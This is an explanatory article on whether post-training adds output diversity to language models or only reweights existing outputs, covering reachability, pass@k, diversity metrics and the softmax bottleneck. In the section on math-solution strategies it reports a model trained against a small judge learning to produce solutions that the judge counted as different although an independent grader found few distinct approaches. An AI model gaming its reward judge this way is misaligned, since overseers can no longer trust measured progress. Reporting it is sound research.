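# Does post-training add output diversity to generative models, or only reweight what they already produce?

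## What would it mean for post-training to add diversity?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution that it has learned from examples. For a language model, the distribution is over strings of text. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

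p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_d | x, y₁, …, y_{d−1})

Two identical requests can therefore return different answers. They differ more often when the model spreads its probability more widely across possible answers, and recent models often spread it very little. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was repeatedly asked to name a random city in the world, the vast majority of its answers were "Valparaíso, Chile".

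Developers train such models in two phases, and researchers mostly blame the later one for answers like this.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. The resulting base model will continue almost any document in roughly the manner of the original. Post-training covers everything afterwards that shapes the model's behaviour. The developers of the open Olmo 3 family released a checkpoint from every stage, so it is a useful example of how much data each stage uses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter base model was pre-trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The later stages use far less data.

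Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but from example responses chosen for it to imitate. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, these were about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by two other language models.

Preference tuning uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts, with about 64,000 human comparisons. They also used a KL penalty to keep the model from moving too far from the one that SFT had produced. Direct preference optimization (DPO)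 needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 Think was trained with DPO on roughly 200,000 pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program as the judge. The model attempts a math problem or coding task, the program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Olmo 3's developers used about 105,000 prompts at this stage.

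SFT can train a model on text that it would hardly ever have written. RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, so it cannot reward an attempt that the model never makes. This limit is the main intuition behind the view that post-training, especially reinforcement learning, only shifts probability among outputs that the base model could already produce. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) take the intuition to its extreme, suggesting that RLVR seems unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in an arbitrary model such as GPT-2.

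The opposing view is that post-training creates outputs that were not there before. This could happen because all of a model's responses depend on the same weights. Rewarding one response therefore also changes the probabilities of others that the model has never drawn, and many small changes might add up to new outputs. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) sums up the literature on RLVR as finding that the set of solvable problems remains largely within the base model's capabilities, though prolonged training can partly extend it. Weighing such findings requires defining "already had" and "not there before."

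### Why the literal question is empty

The obvious definition is that post-training adds diversity if it enlarges the support of the model's distribution, which is the set of outputs with probability above zero.

For a language model this can never happen. The network computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

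Because exponentials are always positive, every token gets some probability at every step. Multiplying these probabilities gives every finite string some probability too. As Wu and colleagues point out, training leaves this nominal support, the set of strings with nonzero probability, unchanged. The base model could already have produced a correct proof of any provable theorem, in the same sense that it could have produced a page of random letters. If "new" means outside the base model's support, no training method can produce a new output.

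There is an exception, though it comes more from how people sample from models than from the models themselves. Many users truncate the distribution before sampling. Under a "top-p" rule with p set to 0.95, the sampler keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and sets the rest to zero. (This p is unrelated to the p used below for the probability of an output.) Karouzos et al. and Wu et al. both sampled with this setting. Truncation makes some strings impossible to sample, and training can make them possible again by raising a token's probability enough that the sampler keeps it.

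The losses from truncation also compound quickly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the share of valid responses surviving a cutoff is the product of the shares surviving at each step, with each step's share averaged over the responses that have survived so far. If each of fifty steps kept 90% of the valid continuations, only about 0.5% of the valid responses would remain. But a user can restore all of them by turning off the cutoff, so a claim that a model "cannot" produce something has to include the decoding settings.

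The same multiplication makes it hard to say what counts as an output. Even if a model gives each token in a 200-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Practically any long text is that improbable word for word, including the texts a model writes every day, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model can produce one exact string of that length. It is more useful to ask about a class of strings, such as all responses that end in the correct answer or all stories set in a desert. From here on, the probability of an "output" means the total probability of such a class.

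### Reachability and the sampling budget

A workable substitute for support asks whether an output would turn up in a realistic number of attempts. Let p be the probability that a single draw gives the output in question. The chance that one draw misses it is 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that k of them all miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and the chance of seeing the output at least once is what remains:

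P(at least once in k draws) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An output with probability p per sample is reachable within k samples if its chance of appearing at least once is not negligible. The threshold for "negligible" is a convention, and for small p its exact value matters less than the size of k. About 3/p samples give a 95% chance of at least one appearance.

Suppose that the base model gives some answer a probability of 0.000001, one in a million, and that post-training raises it to 0.01.

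| Number of draws | Chance of seeing the answer at p = 0.000001 | Chance of seeing the answer at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.996% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | practically 100% |

A user who can draw only 1,000 samples will almost certainly not see the answer from the base model but will almost certainly see it from the post-trained one, so for that user the model has gained an ability. But the training only multiplied an existing probability by 10,000, and a user who could draw three million samples could have gotten the answer from the base model.

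Both descriptions are correct, and much of the disagreement over post-training comes from people choosing different ones. Here, *reweighting* means changing the probabilities of outputs that the base model could already reach in a given number of samples, and *expansion* means making outputs reachable that the base model could not reach in that number. Both terms are defined only for a particular number of samples, so the change in the table is expansion at 1,000 samples and reweighting at three million.

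*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a method of fine-tuning a model on a varied set of its own answers. The case for the method starts from the premise that decoding methods can only reweight the distribution they are given, whereas fine-tuning changes the distribution itself. This is a fair engineering distinction, because only fine-tuning alters the model's weights. Mathematically, though, fine-tuning is also reweighting, because it moves probability among strings that all had some already. The paper's more interesting claim is that the tuned models solved programming problems that the base models had left unsolved. This is a claim of expansion, and it should be reported with the number of samples at which the gains appear, which is a hundred or more.

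A sampling budget also limits what anyone can conclude from failure. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success on a single attempt is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. That chance could still be well above zero, and a search of that size would miss the one-in-a-million answer from the table more than 99 times in 100. So when experimenters report that a base model "could not" solve a problem, they have only put an upper limit on its probability of success, and that limit depends on how many attempts they sampled.

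Research on reasoning uses the same formula under the name pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Here p is the combined probability of all the correct responses, and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Training can raise this average when k is small and lower it when k is large, because the model can become more reliable on some problems while almost never solving others. Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves one of them on 40% of its attempts and the other on 1%. After training, the figures are 90% and 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 20.5%. With 256 attempts, both models are practically certain to solve the easy problem, but the base model is much more likely to solve the hard one, so it scores 96% and the trained model 51%.

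Reliability can also change while reach stays nearly the same. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model answered 56% correctly on the first attempt, while the final Think model answered 93% correctly. Given sixteen attempts, every model they tested solved between 94% and 97%. Post-training here mostly made the model more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve within sixteen attempts.

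Wu and colleagues report a more extreme case, using a set of dice puzzles. Their starting model solved none of the puzzles in four attempts, 54% in 2,048 and all of them in 8,192, while the RLVR-trained version solved them all in 32. RLVR therefore made most of the puzzles newly solvable within 32 attempts, but none within 8,192. The starting model was not strictly a base model, because it had already learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model's solutions. This is common in the RLVR literature, so researchers who claim expansion have to specify the starting model as well as the number of attempts. Experiments disagree on whether RLVR also makes problems solvable that no feasible search of the starting model would have solved.

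Pass@k does not measure the diversity of a model's correct solutions. It counts a problem as solved whether the model can solve it in one way or ten, so post-training could remove nine of those ways without changing the score.

### Three things that "diversity" can mean

Reach and diversity are different quantities, and pure reweighting can raise or lower diversity. In an example from Wu and colleagues, there are only two possible answers, a wrong one at 90% and a right one at 10%. If training multiplies the weight of the right answer by nine and rescales, each answer has a probability of 50%. The effective number of outputs (how many equally likely outputs would give the same spread) rises from about 1.4 to 2. Repeating the step makes the wrong answer 10% and the right one 90%, which brings the effective number back down to 1.4. Both answers remain easy to reach throughout, so a change in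 measured diversity does not prove that a model has gained or lost reachable outputs.

"Diversity" also covers several properties of a model, which need not change together. One is variety across repeated answers to the same prompt, which is what the Valparaíso result concerns. Another is variety across prompts, which is low when a model gives the same phrasing or the same opinions in response to quite different requests. Kirk and colleagues measured both. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored the variety within each set of 16, then pooled one response from every prompt and scored the variety within the pool. RLHF substantially reduced variety across repeated answers, compared with SFT alone. The reduction across prompts was smaller and appeared on only some of their metrics.

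A model could have one kind of diversity without the other. If it gave one fixed answer to each question, but a suitable and distinctive one every time, its answers would vary widely across prompts but not across repeated runs of the same prompt. Neither kind is visible in a single response. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that the loss of diversity persists because post-training often improves the default output, while the narrowing appears only when someone looks at many outputs together.

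The remaining property is the range that a model can produce when a user asks for it. A model might name Valparaíso every time it is asked for a city and still be able to list several hundred cities. Here an output counts as reachable if it turns up under some reasonable prompt, rather than in k draws from one given prompt. A reasonable prompt describes the kind of output wanted without supplying it, since a user can extract nearly any sentence by typing it out and telling the model to repeat it. A model's steerability is how well it responds to such requests.

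Repeated answers can become less varied while this range survives. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that have lost diversity in post-training. When prompted directly, such a model gives the same response again and again. The paper's remedy keeps the weights fixed and asks the model for a set of responses together with their probabilities. In the paper's illustration, the same model then produces a varied set, so the alternatives were still available through a different prompt.

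The product of token probabilities at the start of this section explains why. Separate draws start from the same prompt and are independent of one another, so each is likely to give the most probable answer. In a list, the model conditions each new item on the items before it, which makes repetition improbable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-4o could list all the answers to simple questions with many valid ones. With up to 100 answers allowed, each model covered between 92% and 93% of the valid answers. This measures what the models can do now, but it cannot show whether their range shrank in post-training, because the test included no base models. Outside researchers have no access to a base model for GPT-4o.

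Comparisons that include base models are less encouraging. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) pairs open base models with their official instruction-tuned versions and has them write stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned models varied details such as the setting much less than the base models did, even when the prompt explicitly asked for several stories, the kind of request that increases variety in *Verbalized Sampling*. Both findings can be true, because asking for several outputs may recover a good deal of variety and still leave the tuned model less varied than its base model.

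The kind of request matters too. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between eliciting what a model already knows and steering it towards a new pattern given in the prompt, such as one user's email style or one survey respondent's opinions. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, giving each model a task description and some examples. On the steering tasks, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general capability tests, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. Listing cities draws on what the model already knows, so it is among the easier requests for a post-trained model, and success at it is weak evidence that the model can still imitate an unfamiliar person's writing.

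## How is output diversity measured, and when do the measures disagree?

Standard diversity scores can move in opposite directions on the same texts. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories by the Olmo 3 base model with stories by the final Think model. A score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The choice of score therefore determines whether post-training appears to have increased or reduced the stories' diversity.

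### Counting outputs, words and program parts

If a model gives its possible outputs the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy H and effective number are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

effective number = exp(H)

To use these formulas, someone has to decide which outputs count as the same, which is easy for city names and hard for stories. If every distinct string counts as a different output, sixteen differently worded stories with the same plot get the maximum score of 16.

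Distinct-n avoids whole-text matching by looking at n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. It divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the total number. Longer texts get lower scores because they reuse common words. To correct for this, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). For single tokens, with N different tokens among C in total and a vocabulary of size V, the formula is:

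EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

The denominator is the number of different tokens expected from C uniformly random draws. With a vocabulary of 30,522, it is about 984 for a text of 1,000 tokens, so the correction is small. For 100,000 tokens it is about 29,400, and the correction is large. Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate the diversity of ten dialogue systems. EAD raised the rank correlation with these ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

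EAD still measures only wording. It also pools all the text in a set, so a story that repeats its own sentences lowers the score just as two similar stories do. Repetition within individual stories may explain some of the Olmo base model's low score.

Researchers can compare programs by their structure instead of their words. A parser turns each program into a syntax tree, which shows how its operations nest. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave all variables standard names and calculated the share of small subtrees in two programs that were unique. Renaming a variable therefore adds no measured diversity. Replacing a loop with a recursive function does, even if the results are identical. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign alters few subtrees but can change every result.

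### Comparing meanings

Measures of diversity in meaning usually start with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes, one for each response. The network is trained so that texts with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs.

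The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, turns such similarities into an effective number. It arranges the similarities among n outputs in an n × n matrix K, with 1 for each output's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues λ of K/n add up to 1, so they can stand in for probabilities:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If the outputs form groups, with identical outputs inside each group and zero similarity between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the sample, and the score is the effective number of groups. In other cases, the score depends on the similarity function the researcher picks.

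A diversity score also depends on how much weight it gives rare outputs. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the Vendi Score to a family of scores with an adjustable "order", where lower orders give rare outputs more weight. For 90 copies of one output and 10 of an unrelated one, the standard score, of order 1, is 1.38. At order 0.1 it is 1.90, close to a plain count of two kinds, and at infinite order it is 1.11. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplication, so a study concerned with the loss of rare outputs should report a low-order score.

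A contradiction score uses a classifier trained to decide whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) compares every pair of responses in both directions and counts +1 for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral pair and −1 for an implication. The score can distinguish a "yes" from a "no" even when they share most of their wording. But two stories on unrelated subjects count as neutral, and incoherence raises the score as much as real disagreement does. On prompts about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's answers still contradicted one another on balance, although their embedding distance was 78% lower than the base model's. The researchers could not determine whether the answers reflected several points of view or were just inconsistent.

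### Four outputs and two ideas

Suppose a model gives four ten-word answers, two copies each of two answers that have nothing in common. The eigenvalues of K/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the Vendi Score is exp(log 2) = 2. Of the six possible pairs, two have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the mean pairwise distance is 2/3.

Suppose we now reword every answer without changing its idea, so that the two versions of each idea still share four of their ten words and their embedding similarity drops from 1 to 0.8.

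| Measure | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of exact strings | 2 | 4 |
| Distinct words | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Vendi Score | 2 | 2.77 |
| Mean contradiction score | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Effective number of ideas | 2 | 2 |

Four measures rise although the model has added no idea. The contradiction score stays the same only if the classifier recognises every paraphrase.

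The two embedding measures also behave differently as ideas are added. In a large sample split evenly among unrelated ideas, increasing the number of ideas from ten to twenty doubles the Vendi Score but raises the mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.95.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested diversity measures on sets of responses that crowd workers wrote with either high or low diversity of content, varying the wording in both. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that, for sentences about everyday situations, measures of form agreed poorly with measures of content, which were more reliable.

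### Different wording, same method

Math solutions are a harder test for these measures, because solutions that use different methods still share much of their text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct solutions took the same approach. Two solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two annotators labelled each of 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them.

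Word overlap and embedding distance often contradicted these labels. One reason is that correct solutions to a problem restate the same conditions and format the answer in the same way. The median word overlap was 61%, which leaves little text to distinguish the methods. Small changes in notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, also distorted the scores by pushing solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

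For larger samples, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs. Existing metrics usually distinguished sets with one approach from sets with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

Lee and colleagues then counted the different approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions from Qwen2.5 models. Ordinary RLVR reduced the average from 2.30 to 1.79 in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 in the 7-billion-parameter one. A variant that also rewarded differences in wording reduced it further, to 1.52 in both models. About 81% of that variant's gain in textual diversity during training came from solutions that took the same approach. Rewarding different approaches directly did not work either. A smaller language model judged the solutions during training, and the 3-billion-parameter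 model learned to produce ones that this judge counted as different. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, found only 1.43 to 1.50 approaches. These counts are weak evidence about hard problems because they come from 150 problems that every version of the 3-billion-parameter model could solve at least 16 times.

### Similar meaning, different form

The same measurement problem arises in comparisons between models. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, scored 18 models on 25 metrics covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They collected at least 30 responses per model to each of 279 open-ended prompts, and compared distances between models with distances within a single model:

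N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

D_random is the distance between responses drawn at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if responses from two models differ no more than two responses from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. N was 0.91 for embeddings, calculated as (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101). It was 0.34 for BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, and 0.10 for the stock phrases that close a response. By these measures, the models expressed similar content but differed in wording and habits of presentation.

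In a study of 90 pairs of responses, embedding similarity correlated with human ratings of similarity in meaning (0.42), but not significantly with ratings of similarity in form (0.14). Matching the responses sentence by sentence raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61.

A model's outputs can also become more alike while growing less like those of other models. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five open model families between 2024 and 2026. Distances between outputs of the same model fell on 17 of the 22 metrics that changed significantly, while distances between outputs of different models rose on 14 of 21. Anyone using only embeddings would have concluded that the models were converging, because the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but the sentence-level distance rose by about the same proportion. Model size and architecture also changed over those years, so the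 trend cannot be attributed to post-training.

### Counting only good outputs

Random text scores well on most of these measures, and base models produce a lot of unusable text. Shypula and colleagues therefore proposed "effective semantic diversity", which gives credit only to outputs that meet a quality standard.

One study turned 108 competitive programming problems into open-ended tasks. The model saw a description of the input and could write any function that accepted it. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on all the tests. The model wrote 32 programs per task, and its score was the number of different valid behaviours divided by 32. A base model with four valid programs that all behaved differently would score 12.5%. A tuned model with 30 valid programs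 and ten different behaviours would score 31%, despite its many duplicates.

The experiments covered Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with several post-trained versions of each. Preference-tuned models (here including models trained with reinforcement learning) scored 1.29 standard deviations above their base models on effective semantic diversity, but 2.29 below them on an embedding measure that ignored quality. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models did. They still scored higher on effective semantic diversity because so many more of their programs were valid.

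For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini graded the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. Each pair's score was the difference between the two stories multiplied by both quality grades. Preference-tuned models again scored higher than base models overall, but the raw scores vary more than this overall result suggests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B and four models built on it, averaged over three prompt formats. Tülu 3 is an open post-training recipe, and Instruct is Meta's own version.

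| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Diversity, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 29 | 51 | 4.0 |

The whole gain here comes from SFT. The later Tülu stages reduced variety but raised quality, leaving the adjusted score about the same, while Meta's version scored below the base model. The paper's summary statistics show a large advantage for DPO over SFT in story writing, but the raw scores for all twelve pairings average 16.9 for both.

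The formula also affects the comparison because it multiplies diversity by two quality grades. A grade of 0.33 reduces a model's diversity score to about 11% of its original value, while a grade of 0.89 reduces it to 79%. Multiplying by quality only once would put the base model and the final Tülu model roughly level, at 24 and 25.

### When is it fair to discard bad outputs?

The correction is fair when the user would discard the failures anyway and the test of quality is independent of the training. Someone who wants 32 program ideas has no use for a program that crashes, and whether it crashes doesn't depend on a judge's stylistic preferences. But the test that Shypula and colleagues used is weak, because a function that returns zero for every input would pass.

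Their score measures how many different usable outputs a fixed number of draws will yield, not whether the range of good outputs has narrowed. Someone who can easily check programs could draw 320 from the base model instead of 32, and the tuned model's lead might shrink or disappear. Lee and colleagues also discarded wrong answers, but they compared equal numbers of correct solutions, and by that measure post-training reduced variety. Karouzos and colleagues split the lost diversity into the part due to removing errors and the part due to narrowing among correct answers.

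Filtering for quality biases the comparison towards post-trained models when "good" means "like the output of a post-trained model". GPT-4.1 mini, the judge, is itself post-trained. If it favours polished, conventional stories, it will mark down a base model's stranger ones for being unusual. The risk is greater with contested opinions. A judge that rewards balanced answers will give one-sided ones low grades, so a model that always gives the same balanced answer isn't penalised for leaving them out.

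### What to check in a diversity claim

The metric should match the kind of diversity being claimed. A rise in EAD, which measures variety in wording, is not evidence of new ideas. Embedding distance mostly tracks meaning, so it can fall without responses becoming alike in form.

Sampling temperature divides the model's token scores before the softmax, so values below 1 shift probability toward tokens that are already likely. At a temperature of 0.6, a 90–10 split between two tokens becomes 97.5–2.5. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the Olmo base model is 1.0. Qiu and colleagues used 1.0, so the two studies' absolute scores are not comparable.

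The number of samples can change a score even when the model stays the same. If a model produces two unrelated ideas equally often, the mean pairwise distance is 2/3 for four evenly split outputs, 4/7 for eight, and close to 1/2 for a very large sample. The Vendi Score stays at 2 in this example, but in general it cannot exceed the number of samples. The share of distinct valid programs falls as the sample grows, because later programs increasingly repeat behaviours already seen.

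If the researchers filtered outputs for quality, the diversity score depends on who or what judged them and on whether the score is calculated per draw or per accepted output.

The prompt format alone can determine the result, since base models have not learned to follow bare instructions and often need examples. In the story test, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a quality-adjusted diversity score of 18.0 with only instructions and 10.1 with two examples added. The Tülu DPO version scored 17.9 and 17.7, respectively. Post-training therefore made almost no difference with the first prompt but raised the score by about 75% with the second.

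## How many valid alternatives can a model of a given size represent?

A network's size limits which distributions it can represent, and post-training normally leaves that size unchanged. If a base model is too small to give several valid continuations their proper probabilities, its post-trained version has the same limit. The known limits apply to next-token probabilities, and they are more likely to make those probabilities inaccurate than to restrict the model to a fixed set of answers.

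### From one vector to a whole vocabulary

At each step, a language model converts the text so far (the context) into a vector e of h numbers. Here h is the model's width, which is 5,120 in the open model OLMo-2 13B. The final layer holds another vector of the same length, wⱼ, for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary. The score of token j is the dot product of the two vectors:

zⱼ = wⱼ · e

The softmax then turns the d scores into probabilities. Vocabularies often contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the model has to derive all their probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers.

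In 2018, Yang and colleagues expressed the resulting limit as a condition on the rank of a matrix and named it the softmax bottleneck. Let A be a table of the true log-probabilities, with one row for each of n contexts and one column for each token. The model's own table of scores is an n × h matrix multiplied by an h × d matrix, so its rank is at most h. This means that every row is a weighted sum of the same h rows. To get log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts a constant from each row, which can raise the rank by one. The model can therefore match all the contexts exactly only if:

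rank(A) ≤ h + 1

Representing every possible distribution exactly would take a width of about d, as Zucchet, Lee and Linderman note in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026). But a table whose rank is too high for the model to match exactly can still be very close to one the model can produce, so rank alone doesn't tell us how large the errors will be.

Chang and McCallum described a more concrete failure in 2022. A single context vector cannot give high probability to several words if their vectors surround the vector of an unsuitable word. Suppose that the vector for word C lies exactly halfway between the vectors for A and B. C's score is then the average of the other two scores, which gives:

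p(C) = √(p(A) × p(B))

If the model gives A and B equal probability, it must give C the same probability. In a context where A and B are valid but C is not, an even split therefore gives A and B at most one third each. Training could move C's vector to prevent this, but each token has only one vector, which has to work in every context.

### The cost of each additional valid token

Zucchet and colleagues find that a distribution becomes harder to store, represent and learn as k, the number of equally valid next tokens, grows. They call this the curse of ambiguity. After "the cat sat on the", for example, "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable. They analyse the final layer on its own, using a simplified model in which each of the k valid tokens has a true probability of 1/k and every other token has a probability of zero.

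To see the effect on storage, suppose that n contexts have random vectors and that each has its own random set of k valid tokens. A simple way to store them is to add one pattern per context to the final layer's weights. Each pattern raises the scores of the right tokens when its context's vector comes in. The vectors of different contexts overlap slightly, so the other patterns add noise, with a variance of about nk/(hd). More valid tokens mean more places where patterns can interfere. The layer can recover the right tokens as long as the noise stays small compared with the signal, so the number of contexts it can store scales as:

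n ∝ hd/k

The product hd is the number of weights in the final layer. The researchers count how many different ways hd weights could assign token sets to contexts, and use this count to show that no other choice of weights improves on this scaling by more than logarithmic factors.

They also trained final layers with h = d = 128. These could store about 1,028 contexts with four valid tokens each, or 385 with sixteen, a reduction by a factor of 2.7. Across the full range they tested, from one valid token to 32, each doubling of the number of valid tokens reduced capacity by about 41%, somewhat less than the 50% that the formula predicts.

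Picking out a particular set of tokens uses capacity. When nearly every token is valid, the layer can record the few invalid ones instead, so the capacity needed falls again. A uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary has the highest possible entropy but requires no storage.

### Why the width must be at least 2k

Storage depends on the number of contexts. A separate theorem asks what width a model would need if it could choose an ideal vector for every context. Provided that the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and is larger than h, the final layer can represent every possible set of k equally likely tokens if and only if:

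h ≥ 2k

We can see why a width of 2k is enough by giving each token its own number t and the vector (t, t², …, tʰ). A token's score is then a polynomial in t of degree at most h, and the context vector supplies the coefficients. To make the tokens in a set S the joint winners, the model needs a polynomial that reaches its maximum at exactly those tokens:

score(t) = a − ∏ (t − tᵢ)², with one factor for each token i in S

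The product is zero for tokens in S and positive for all others, so the tokens in S tie for the top score, a. With k squared factors, the polynomial has degree 2k. For one valid token, it is a parabola that peaks at that token and needs a width of 2. For two, it has two equal peaks and needs a width of 4. A classical result about polytopes, the many-dimensional versions of polygons, shows that no arrangement of the token vectors works with a smaller width.

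This representation is exact only in the limit, because the softmax never gives a token zero probability. The model has to multiply all its scores by an ever larger number to push the probabilities of invalid tokens towards zero. The polynomial arrangement also leaves tiny gaps between valid and invalid tokens when k is large, so a small error in the context vector would make it fail. Zucchet and colleagues prove that random token vectors can tolerate small errors if the width is at least some constant times k log(d/k). They don't give the constant, so this more realistic theorem doesn't give a number for any actual model.

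### Slower and noisier learning

The remaining results are about how quickly a model learns an ambiguous distribution. Error here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) over tokens drawn from the true distribution. It is zero when the predicted and true distributions are the same.

Consider a single context, with all scores starting at zero, and suppose for now that training uses the true probabilities. Each valid token's target is only 1/k, so its score rises more slowly when there are more of them. Let t now stand for the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps. When k is much smaller than d, the error is roughly:

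early in training: log(d/k) − t/k

late in training: k/t

Late in training, a context with ten valid tokens needs ten times as many steps as a context with one to reach the same error.

In practice, the training data show the model one sampled token at a time. Each sample pushes up the score of one valid token relative to the others, so the scores keep fluctuating around their correct values. For a small, constant learning rate η, the extra error this causes settles at:

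η(k − 1) / (4k)

The extra error is zero for one valid token and η/8 for two, where η is the learning rate, and it levels off at η/4 as the number of valid tokens grows. Going from two valid tokens to a thousand therefore only nearly doubles it. The error also shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, which developers usually lower as training goes on. The main text of the paper sets η to 1 and leaves it out of the formula, which makes the error look permanent.

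Any learner would face some of this difficulty, whatever its architecture. Seeing each of k equally likely tokens at least once takes k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) draws on average, which is about 11 draws for five tokens and 519 for a hundred. Supervised fine-tuning often provides only one example response per prompt, in which case a model can learn the range of good responses only by generalising across similar prompts. Zucchet and colleagues expect the curse to be a particular problem for fine-tuning when its data differ greatly from the pre-training data.

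### Tests on whole transformers

To test the theory on a complete model, the researchers needed text with a known distribution. They counted the three-word sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and generated new text by drawing each word according to how often it had followed the previous two. This gave them the correct next-word distribution for about 1.1 million two-word contexts. They then trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of the generated text.

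Among equally common contexts, the model's error grew with the effective number of next words. The model consistently gave some probability to words that should not have followed the context, so its distributions had more entropy than the correct ones. Using a wider vector at the final layer and training on the full distributions instead of sampled words both reduced the error mainly in ambiguous contexts, which fits the theory. Extra parameters and longer training helped about equally at every level of ambiguity.

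Nobody knows the correct distribution for natural text, so Zucchet and colleagues used the predictions of the OLMo-2 13B base model as a stand-in. They measured how far the predictions of the OLMo-2 1B base model departed from these at about 51 million positions in a pre-training corpus. The gap again grew with the effective number of next tokens. Among contexts of similar estimated frequency, the correlation between the two reached 0.61 on logarithmic scales.

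This test is much weaker than the one on generated text. The 13B model has the same kind of final layer, so if the theory is right, its own predictions are least accurate in the ambiguous contexts being tested. Some of the measured error may come from this larger model, and errors that the two models share don't show up. The researchers also had to estimate how common each context was by counting how many others had similar internal vectors. On the generated text, where they could check this method, the estimate's correlation with the true frequency was 0.86 across positions in the text but only 0.30 when every distinct context counted once, so the method is unreliable for rare contexts.

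### What a limit on one token means for whole answers

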